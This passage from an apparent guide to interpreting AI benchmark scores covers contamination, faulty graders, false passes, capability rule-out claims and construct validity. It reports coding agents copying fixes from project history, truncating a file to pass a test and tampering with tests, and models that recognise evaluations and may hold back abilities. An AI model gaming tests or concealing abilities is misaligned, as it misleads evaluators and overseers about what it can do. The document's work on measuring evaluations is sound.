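| 30% | 77.9% | 73.6% | 71.4% |
| 40% | 76.7% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% |

If a reader knows only that Model A had seen between 10% and 40% of the test items, its accuracy on unseen items could be anywhere from about 67% to 79%. Even a small share can explain a narrow lead. Suppose Model B scored 77% and had seen none of the items. If Model A solves 95% of the items it has seen, having seen one in six would account for its entire lead.

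The accuracy on unseen items may differ from the score Model A would have had without exposure. Exposure adds s(q − c) points, where c is the share of the seen items that the model would have solved anyway. In the 20% example, if the seen items are as hard as the others, c is 76% and the gain is just under 4 points. The gain is 1 point if the seen items are easier and c is 90%, and 9 points if they are harder and c is 50%.

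Estimating the share s is the main difficulty. Shihab and colleagues derived a guaranteed lower limit for it, but the limit was zero in every audit of 512 items. Certifying a share of 10% to 20% would take between 3,500 and 79,000 items in each comparison group, far more than most benchmarks contain.

Some launch posts now mention the problem in footnotes. Ganhotra quotes OpenAI's April 2026 post on GPT-5.5, in which OpenAI says in a note on the SWE-Bench Pro score that labs have seen "evidence of memorization". Anthropic says in a footnote to its post on Claude Opus 4.7 that its memorisation screens flag "a subset of problems" in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. That subset could be 2% of the items or 40%, and the table shows how much the difference matters. Ganhotra asks developers to publish a second score on any cleaner part of a benchmark. That score would directly estimate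 u if the screens catch most of the exposed items and the remaining items are about as hard as those removed.

### Forgetting during training

Seeing test questions may add little to a model's score if it happened early in a long training run. Bordt and colleagues trained small models from scratch, inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data between 4 and 144 times, and held out 10,000 other questions for comparison. They measured training length against the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 training tokens per model parameter.

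Contamination had a large effect on models trained to that length. A model with 774 million parameters correctly answered 49% of the questions withheld from training, 65% of those it had seen four times and 96% of those it had seen 144 times. Longer training weakened the effect. In a model with 124 million parameters trained on 15 times the recommended amount of data, 12 copies of each question spread through the data made no detectable difference. In another run, all the copies appeared early in training, and after five times the recommended amount of clean data, the model had forgotten even the questions it had seen 144 times.

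The team also tested OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Showing a partly trained version the benchmark questions four times raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points. Many modern models are trained on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. OLMo-7B used 17.5 times the recommended amount, and Llama 3 70B used more than 10 times.

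These results make it less likely that a few stray copies of a benchmark explain a high score. They give less reason to dismiss copies that recur throughout training, which the models retained best. Given the same amount of data, larger models also gained more from contamination. Four copies added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for one with 1.6 billion parameters. Models also have little time to forget material they see late in training, and the developers of Soofi S measured their scores at the end of the phase that contained the reworded GPQA questions. OpenAI's probe also shows that frontier models still retain some benchmark items after very long training, perhaps because code from popular projects such as Django appears online many times.

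### Private benchmarks

Keeping the questions secret is the obvious protection against contamination. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested whether secrecy also keeps a benchmark useful for longer. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest level reached, that it can no longer separate them. For each of 60 benchmarks, they compared the gap between the first and fifth models' scores with the uncertainty of those scores. They rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated, and found no significant difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks.

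This result suggests that a benchmark can stop separating the best models even if it is kept secret. It does not show that contamination is harmless, because saturation and contamination are different things. If the best models all reach 95% on a private test because they have mastered the task, the test is saturated but the scores are accurate. On a public test, contamination may inflate one model's score and widen the gap at the top, making the test look less saturated.

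The comparison is also weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95% Wilson interval for the saturation rate among private benchmarks in general would run from 15% to 85%. Akhtar and colleagues nonetheless use the result to reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster.

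## Checking whether a pass means the task was solved

Even if a model has never seen the test items, its score can be wrong because graders make mistakes. A grader may reject correct work (a false fail), which makes the model look weaker than it is, or accept wrong work (a false pass), which makes it look stronger.

A single run can contain both false passes and false failures. Suppose 5% of Model A's 400 passes and 30% of its 100 failures are false. It then solved 380 + 30 = 410 items, or 82%. If instead 15% of the passes and 10% of the failures are false, it solved 340 + 10 = 350 items, or 70%. The reported score is 80% in both cases. Telling them apart requires auditing both the passes and the failures, but many published audits cover only one.

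### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, so the audit looked at failures. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI found material faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Of these, 49 had tests that were too strict, 26 had tests for functions that the description didn't mention, and seven had other problems.

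A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too strict. The task is to produce diagrams that show a program's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original programmer chose and that isn't in the task description. A model that writes the same logic under another name fails with an import error before the tests check any behaviour.

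In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the tests cover three bugs but the description mentions only one. The original programmer had fixed all three, which were in the same function, with a single change. OpenAI's models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

If a model fails all 82 faulty tasks because it doesn't know what their tests demand, it can score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to improve without that knowledge. A model can exceed 83.6% by guessing or remembering what the tests demand, as Claude Fable 5 may have done to score 95%.

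OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because o3 had trouble with them. Overly strict tests are most likely to turn up in such tasks, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362. Since o3 reliably passed those, their tests probably accept most correct work. They may also accept wrong work, which can't be found by auditing failures.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026 OpenAI published the audit that led it to stop recommending SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and this pipeline judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI found four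 main kinds of fault:

- Some tests enforce details of the code that the description doesn't specify.
- Some descriptions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a model could not reasonably infer.
- Some tests check too little, so incomplete work passes.
- Some descriptions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asks for one space and the hidden test expects two.

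The true share of broken tasks may be higher than OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, because the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag were not reviewed further. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that the benchmark's maintainers later repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, which took 404 hours of engineers' time.

The 80.3% score means the model passed 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that check too little explain some of those passes. But that was the label the engineers chose most often on only about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), so the model probably also passed tasks with requirements missing from the description. It could have guessed the requirements, remembered them or looked up the original fixes.

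### Faulty questions and model rankings

Question-and-answer benchmarks have similar faults, such as ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys or grading software that marks correct answers wrong. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a grader that rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00" when the answer was "$5".

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, cite an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which about 5% of the questions were invalid. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last to second among the models compared after other researchers corrected the benchmark. This is probably because strong models answer nearly all of the valid questions correctly, so their ranking depends mostly on how they happen to answer the faulty ones. When scores are that close, a big jump in rank may be only a small change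 in points.

The Stanford team looked for a way to find such questions without reading them all. If the average score is a good summary of ability, models that get a given question right should tend to do better on the rest of the test. A question that weak models pass and strong models fail breaks this pattern, so the method flags it for an expert to check. On nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions had evident flaws. The method can't flag a question that every model fails, such as an impossible coding task, because when every model gets the same result, that result can't correlate with scores on the rest of the test.

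Stanford HAI's article on this research overstates the finding by saying that 5% of benchmarks could have serious flaws. In the paper, the 5% refers to questions in GSM8K.

### Tests that accept wrong work

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) audited passes on SWE-bench Verified. It used AI models to write extra tests for the code that each fix affects, then to write plausible but wrong fixes and add tests that catch them. Of the 11,041 passing solutions from the 30 leading agents, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger tests. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place.

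In one example, a Django task, the code passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tries only a text password. In 25 solutions, the agent left out the step that converts the password to text, so a password stored as a number would cause an error. The human programmer included that step, but the issue's summary doesn't mention it, and reviewers could disagree about whether leaving it out makes a solution wrong.

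*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to settle such disputes by checking each solution against the task description. An AI agent looks for a requirement that the solution may violate and writes a test for it. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it, the solution under review fails it, and a second AI agent agrees that the description requires the tested behaviour. The method rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks. The table shows the three largest.

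| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Share rejected | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied nearly two thirds of the attempts. DeepSWE's makers wrote its tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from old projects.

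Estimates of how much wrong work passes differ widely. Rajan checked 1,344 passing solutions on DeepSWE and found 12 (0.9%) to be wrong. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each researcher counts as wrong. In another part of the same study, Rajan took 873 solutions from a coding agent's training data, all of which had passed their tests, and compared them with the reference fixes. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently on some input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the task description mentions. A model reviewer classified only 6.9% as wrong fixes, because many of the differences were harmless, such as the order of the output.

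These studies leave little doubt that coding tests accept some wrong work, but they don't reliably establish how often. The "after" scores in the table also aren't estimates of true ability, because Yao and colleagues removed false passes without looking for false fails. A model that lost credit for correct work on one of OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks is still missing that credit.

### Passes won by shortcuts

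An agent can also pass without doing the task. In one DeepSWE task, the tests required a compressed file to be smaller than another but never opened it. One model cut off the end of the file, which made it smaller and unreadable.

A more common shortcut is to copy the answer. SWE-Bench Pro came with each project's full history, including the later change that fixed the bug. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve found Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had copied the fix in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, but the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found the same problem. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, agents took fixes from the project history and from the web, and CAIS blocked access to both before publishing its own scores. NIST calls this solution contamination and points out that a programmer fixing a new bug can't look up how someone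 else will later fix it.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because of the copying. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro. The model had not changed, so the rise came from the change of test.

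Jain, of the coding-tool company Cursor, measured how many points the copying added to agents' scores by comparing two setups. The standard setup let agents read the project history and use the internet, while the sealed one removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro, standard | SWE-Bench Pro, sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
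| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55 points of its score. It lost only 14 points in the sealed setup, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of the copied tasks without help. The share of copied passes therefore greatly overstates how much copying inflated the score. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point, even though Datacurve had found that it copied too.

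Shortcuts can also reverse a ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points in the standard setup and trailed it by 4.5 in the sealed one. Jain warns that the size of these gaps depends on the prompt, because telling a model to work without stopping led to more attempts at copying. Blocking the internet may also remove legitimate help, such as documentation.

Some evaluators now check for shortcuts routinely. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the model developer Poolside, states that all four of its agent benchmarks were open to such shortcuts. Poolside removed the leaked project history, searched its own runs for copied answers and found no significant cheating. Under Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, an AI judge reads the full record of every passing attempt on Terminal-Bench 4.1, and an attempt scores zero if the agent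 fetched the answer or tampered with the tests. An agent that searches for the answer, finds nothing and then solves the task still passes.

Closing these routes doesn't fix weak tests. Rajan asked models to write wrong solutions that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. One solution configured secure connections only for the exact file names that the test used. After SWE-Bench Pro was repaired, the attack still worked on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. These rates come from models that were asked to write wrong solutions, and ordinary runs may contain far fewer such passes.

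### Correcting for a grader's error rates

When an AI model grades the answers, evaluators can measure its mistakes and adjust the score. They need a calibration set, which is a sample of answers that people have also graded. The true-pass rate is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and the false-pass rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes. If a model's true score is θ, the grader will on average pass

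observed pass rate = true-pass rate × θ + false-pass rate × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

corrected score = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

Rogan and Gladen published a formula in 1978 for correcting a test's results using its known error rates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders. Suppose a grader passes 30% of a model's answers, and in calibration it passed 10% of wrong answers and 95% of correct ones. The corrected score is (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10), or about 24%. About a quarter of the passes are false, despite the grader's low error rates, because the model gave many more wrong answers than correct ones.

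The same grader would understate a very good model's score. With these error rates, false passes and false fails cancel out at a true score of 67%. The grader overstates scores below that and understates scores above it. It also makes the measured gap between any two models 15% smaller than the true gap.

The correction makes the result less precise. If the 30% comes from 500 answers, its 95% margin of error is ±4 points. If the evaluators estimated the grader's error rates from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the margin on the corrected 24% is about ±7 points, and most of the extra uncertainty comes from the false-pass rate. The correction can become useless with a weak grader. If a grader passes 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, the formula divides by 0.2, which multiplies any error in the observed rate by five. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes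 that the method assumes a grader that does better than chance.

Evaluators also have to put the right error rate into the formula. Rajan had an AI judge decide whether newly written tests would catch known wrong solutions, then ran the tests to check. Of the 61 approvals that could be checked this way, 30 were wrong. These figures give the share of approvals that were wrong, but the formula needs the share of bad tests that the judge approved, which also depends on how many bad tests it rejected.

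*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that an evaluator who calibrates a grader once and reuses the error rates for other models assumes those rates are the same for every model. Suppose Models A and B both truly solve 76% of the items, and the grader passes 95% of the correct answers from each. If Model A's wrong answers are more persuasive, the grader might pass 30% of them but only 10% of Model B's. Model A would then score 79.4% and Model B 74.6%, even though they are equally good. Applying the same correction to both scores would widen the gap, so the evaluator needs a calibration sample from each model.

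## Checking claims that a model cannot do something

Suppose Model A's developer also runs it ten times on a simulated attack against a company's computer network. Model A fails every time, the grader is right about all ten failures, and the developer states in its model report that Model A cannot carry out such attacks. One success would have proved that Model A can do the task in at least one setup, but the failures may come from the setup instead of the model. The developer's claim therefore holds only if the ten attempts gave Model A a fair chance.

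### How a setup can hold a model back

A model may fail a test because the prompt doesn't make clear what counts as an answer, or because the model lacks a tool that any real user would have. Meta concluded from low scores on its cybersecurity tests that language models were unlikely to help attackers much. Other researchers repeated the tests, letting the model reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, adds that the model still had no dangerous hacking ability, so Meta's conclusion was true even though its tests were not good evidence for it.

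Giving a model too few attempts can also understate what it can do. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Counting the best of several attempts is unfair in a comparison where only one of two models gets them, but it is suitable for checking a claim that a model cannot do something, because someone who wants a result can keep trying. Anthropic once planned to give models ten attempts at such tasks and count one success as a pass. It reasoned that a developer could probably easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time.

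Counting refusals as failures can make a model look less capable than it is. Claude Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond was 38 points lower when Vals AI counted refused questions as wrong. A score lowered by refusals shows that the safeguards worked during the test, but it is no longer reassuring if someone bypasses them. To support a claim about ability, evaluators need to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

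Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, can bring out abilities that prompting misses. Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed this and other ways of improving a finished model in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most techniques improved performance as much as increasing the original training computation more than fivefold would have, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. People also invent new techniques after a model's release, so a model that fails a task when tested may succeed a year later without any change to the model.

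### What ten failures in a row allow

Even with a good setup, ten failures leave a lot of room for chance. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the largest p for which that probability is at least 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten independent attempts to break into a network, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^0.1, or about 26%. A model that succeeds one time in four would fail all ten attempts about 6% of the time. For a larger number of attempts n, all of them failures, the limit is close to 3/n.

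| Failures in a row | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten more attempts, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

This limit is one-sided, since only a high success rate would be a problem. A two-sided 95% interval for ten failures would reach 31%.

The attempts must also be independent examples of whatever the claim covers. If the developer makes ten attempts at each of ten attack tasks and all 100 fail, the 3% limit applies only to the average success rate on those ten tasks, not to such attacks in general. If Model A always solves some attacks and never solves others, repeating a task adds no information, and the 100 failures are compatible with the model solving 26% of such attacks.

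More attempts can't make up for a poor setup, because they only measure the chance of success with one prompt, one set of tools and one token budget. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *The Last Ones*, a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A thousand failures at 2.5 million tokens would show that the success rate at that budget is below 0.3%, but not what it is at 30 million.

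### Larger budgets in cyber tests

Evaluators used to have a reasonable excuse for small token budgets. Extra tokens mostly added cost because older models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes. But in March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, reported that models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

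AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an average cost of around $10 per attempt at the 50-million-token limit, and a maximum below $60. An attacker could easily afford that. An evaluator pays much more in total, because a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several attempts at each. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so steady gains on hard tasks require exponentially larger budgets.

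AISI later expressed the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on its cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from it. Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a fixed budget is most likely to run out on the longest tasks.

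The effect is much smaller on some other tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, AISI, 2026) compared usual budgets with larger ones. The table shows the gains on five benchmarks, averaged over six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
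| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. The gains on the two coding tests were small partly because their usual budgets were already generous. AISI found that scores on those tests rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, hardly moved even though the usual budget was tiny. Similarly, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that higher spending raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but didn't necessarily raise them on a test of defending computer systems.

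The AISI team also let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25.2 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker usually finds out whether an attempt to break in has worked. It is much less realistic for questions whose answers nobody can check.

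### Safety reports from three companies

Developers use claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability to justify releasing it with lighter safeguards. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and argued that most don't explain why their results show that the models are safe.

OpenAI reported four biology tests of o3, which scored close to the ceiling on one and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, but it didn't explain why o3 had not reached that point or what result would have changed its conclusion.

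Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. The company mentioned open-ended testing by experts but published results only from six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison.

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests the decision depended on. Anthropic had written in its earlier report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that one biology test was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. It used the same test in the Claude 4 report, stated that the models were below the threshold, and didn't mention the earlier warning.

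Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 from its predecessor. METR had got 0.51 from that predecessor, so the two evaluators' scores for the same model differed far more than Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic said in its report that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allows that there may have been a good reason.

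He calls his examples of weak elicitation cherry-picked, so they don't show how common the problem was. High scores on written tests don't prove that a model is dangerous, as the novices' disappointing results in Active Site's laboratory trial suggest. But a company that makes a rule-out claim has to explain why its results support the claim, and these reports mostly didn't.

Companies had already begun to move away from firm claims that their strongest models lacked dangerous capabilities in biology. Anthropic said in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might have such capabilities, and released it with stronger safeguards. In July, OpenAI said in its system card for ChatGPT agent that it was treating the model as highly capable in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic was also more tentative in ruling out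 dangerous capabilities for Mythos 5. Reporting of test budgets has improved somewhat too. AISI noted in March 2026 that some organisations now state their token and time limits, though not consistently.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

AI sceptics' claims about what models can't do also need to rest on tests that give the models a fair chance. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapses on puzzles above a certain size. The Apple team tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four kinds of puzzle, with 25 attempts at each size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A solution for n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

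The models solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles with few disks but almost never succeeded with more than about eight. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed, and giving them the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, raised three objections:

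- Some solutions were too long for the models to write. At about 10 tokens per move, 13 disks take roughly 82,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000.
- Some puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, this is impossible, yet the models got zero for failing.
- Models did well when they could answer with a program. Asked for code that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models were highly accurate, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise estimate.

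Apple's team then revised its paper, dropping towers above 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The revision calls those River Crossing puzzles less suitable for testing, but they can't be solved at all. It gives a good answer to the objection that the solutions were too long for the models to write out. With eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal or wrong move around move 40 of 255, long before they could have run out of tokens. In River Crossing, they mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

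An independent replication supports part of each side's case. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on only solvable River Crossing puzzles. The model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four, and the hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat that held three. On the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, but the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

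Small errors could explain much of this. A model that gets 99% of moves right would complete 73% of five-disk towers, 8% of eight-disk towers and almost no ten-disk towers. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a version with shuffled disk labels, to rule out memorised solutions, and found that a formula for accumulating random errors fits the collapse well. But the error rate can't be the same for towers of every size. A typical first error at move 40 would imply that about 2.5% of moves are wrong. At that rate, more than half of five-disk attempts would fail, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. Each move therefore seems to be harder for the model in larger towers, which also need more moves.

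Apple's experiments do support the narrow claim that these models couldn't reliably write out long solutions without tools. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to measure reasoning and the standard programs are probably in the training data. The point about training data is also a fair reply to Lawsen's test, since a model may remember the program. But a failure to carry out hundreds of moves still doesn't show a general limit on reasoning. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves by splitting it into tiny steps and having models vote on each one.

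### Findings that newer models outgrew

A claim that was true of the models of its time can also become false later. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend of effect size against model release date. They called a finding expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026.

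By that measure, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had strengthened. The expired ones were mostly failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or overlooking facts in the middle of long documents. Findings about preferences and judgment lasted better. For example, AI judges' preference for their own writing had grown stronger. The verdicts describe a trend across models, so an expired weakness may still be severe in some.

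Testing only newer models can't show whether the original finding was wrong. That requires testing the original model again, first in the original setup and then in a better one. If the better setup removes the failure, the claim that the model couldn't do the task was wrong when it was published. If the original model still fails but newer ones succeed, the claim was right about the original model but doesn't apply to the newer ones.

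In 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the works it cited in short literature reviews didn't exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented citations. That result doesn't cast doubt on the original count. By contrast, the conclusion that models can't solve River Crossing with six pairs was wrong from the start, because the test made success impossible.

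Some claims are already out of date when they are published. In the blog post *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes an April 2026 *PLOS One* paper which concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain biology questions. The paper tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The comparison may be accurate for GPT-4o, and the paper acknowledges this limitation, but a general conclusion about generative AI required testing a current model.

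Contamination can also make a weakness look cured, because well-known failures, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", appear all over the web.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use, for example by following its instructions more carefully or holding back an ability that the evaluators are looking for. OpenAI reports that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of its behaviour) in 96% of cases.

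A model can consider the possibility without acting on it, so the 96% doesn't show how often the model changed its behaviour. But the figure makes a failed test weaker evidence that the model can't do the task, because evaluators can no longer assume it was trying as hard as it would elsewhere. Giving the model more attempts doesn't solve this if it holds back every time.

### What a sound rule-out claim contains

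The developer should set a threshold before testing and explain why a model scoring below it would be safe. As in an equivalence test, a threshold chosen after seeing the results proves little, because the developer can always place it just above the score. The threshold should also be tied to what a model could do outside the test. For example, "below 50% on our hacking exercises" is useful only if the developer explains what a model scoring 50% could do to a real network.

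The report should also document the effort behind the result, including which prompts and tools the evaluators tried, how many tokens and attempts the model had, how the harness treated refusals, and whether anyone fine-tuned the model for the task. A chart of success against budget is especially useful. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat curve is stronger evidence of a limit, but only for that harness, since better tools might make it rise again.

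Finally, the claim must leave a margin for better elicitation. Suppose Model A's developer decides in advance to add strong safeguards if the model can complete eight-hour hacking tasks 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the test gives a time horizon of two hours, which leaves a fourfold margin. But AISI's estimate for the best models rose about sevenfold when the budget increased to 50 million tokens, and a similar rise would take Model A to 14 hours. The developer would therefore have to repeat the test with the larger budget or add the safeguards anyway.

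## Reading a score as a broad ability or as human-level performance

Suppose Model A's 80% on the coding test passes every check so far, with enough items and runs, fair settings, unseen tasks and a reliable grader. The score still can't establish the developer's public claim that Model A can do an engineer's work, because the test covers only part of the job and no engineer took it.

### What a score is evidence for

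Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability people cite it for. To assess it, Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into the ability of interest, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key. The score is good evidence about the ability if the items cover its important parts and little else affects the result. The evidence is stronger if models that do well on the test also do well on similar tests and in real settings.

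Model A's test covers bugs and small missing features in existing Python projects. It has no items on deciding what to build, reviewing a colleague's code or keeping a program running for years. The score is reasonable evidence that Model A can make well-described repairs to Python libraries, but weak evidence of its broader software engineering ability. A score can also depend on skills the claim isn't about. About a fifth of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a set format, so a model can solve the problem and still lose the point for formatting.

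Some gaps in a benchmark's coverage are hard to notice. AIME is a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a high AIME score wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers.

In medicine, writers often cite exam results as evidence that a model can diagnose patients. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft note that such exams usually supply the patient's history, physical examination and test results together, then list possible answers. A doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. The team therefore built SDBench from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The person or model being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and a second model, which has the full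 case file, reveals findings only when asked.

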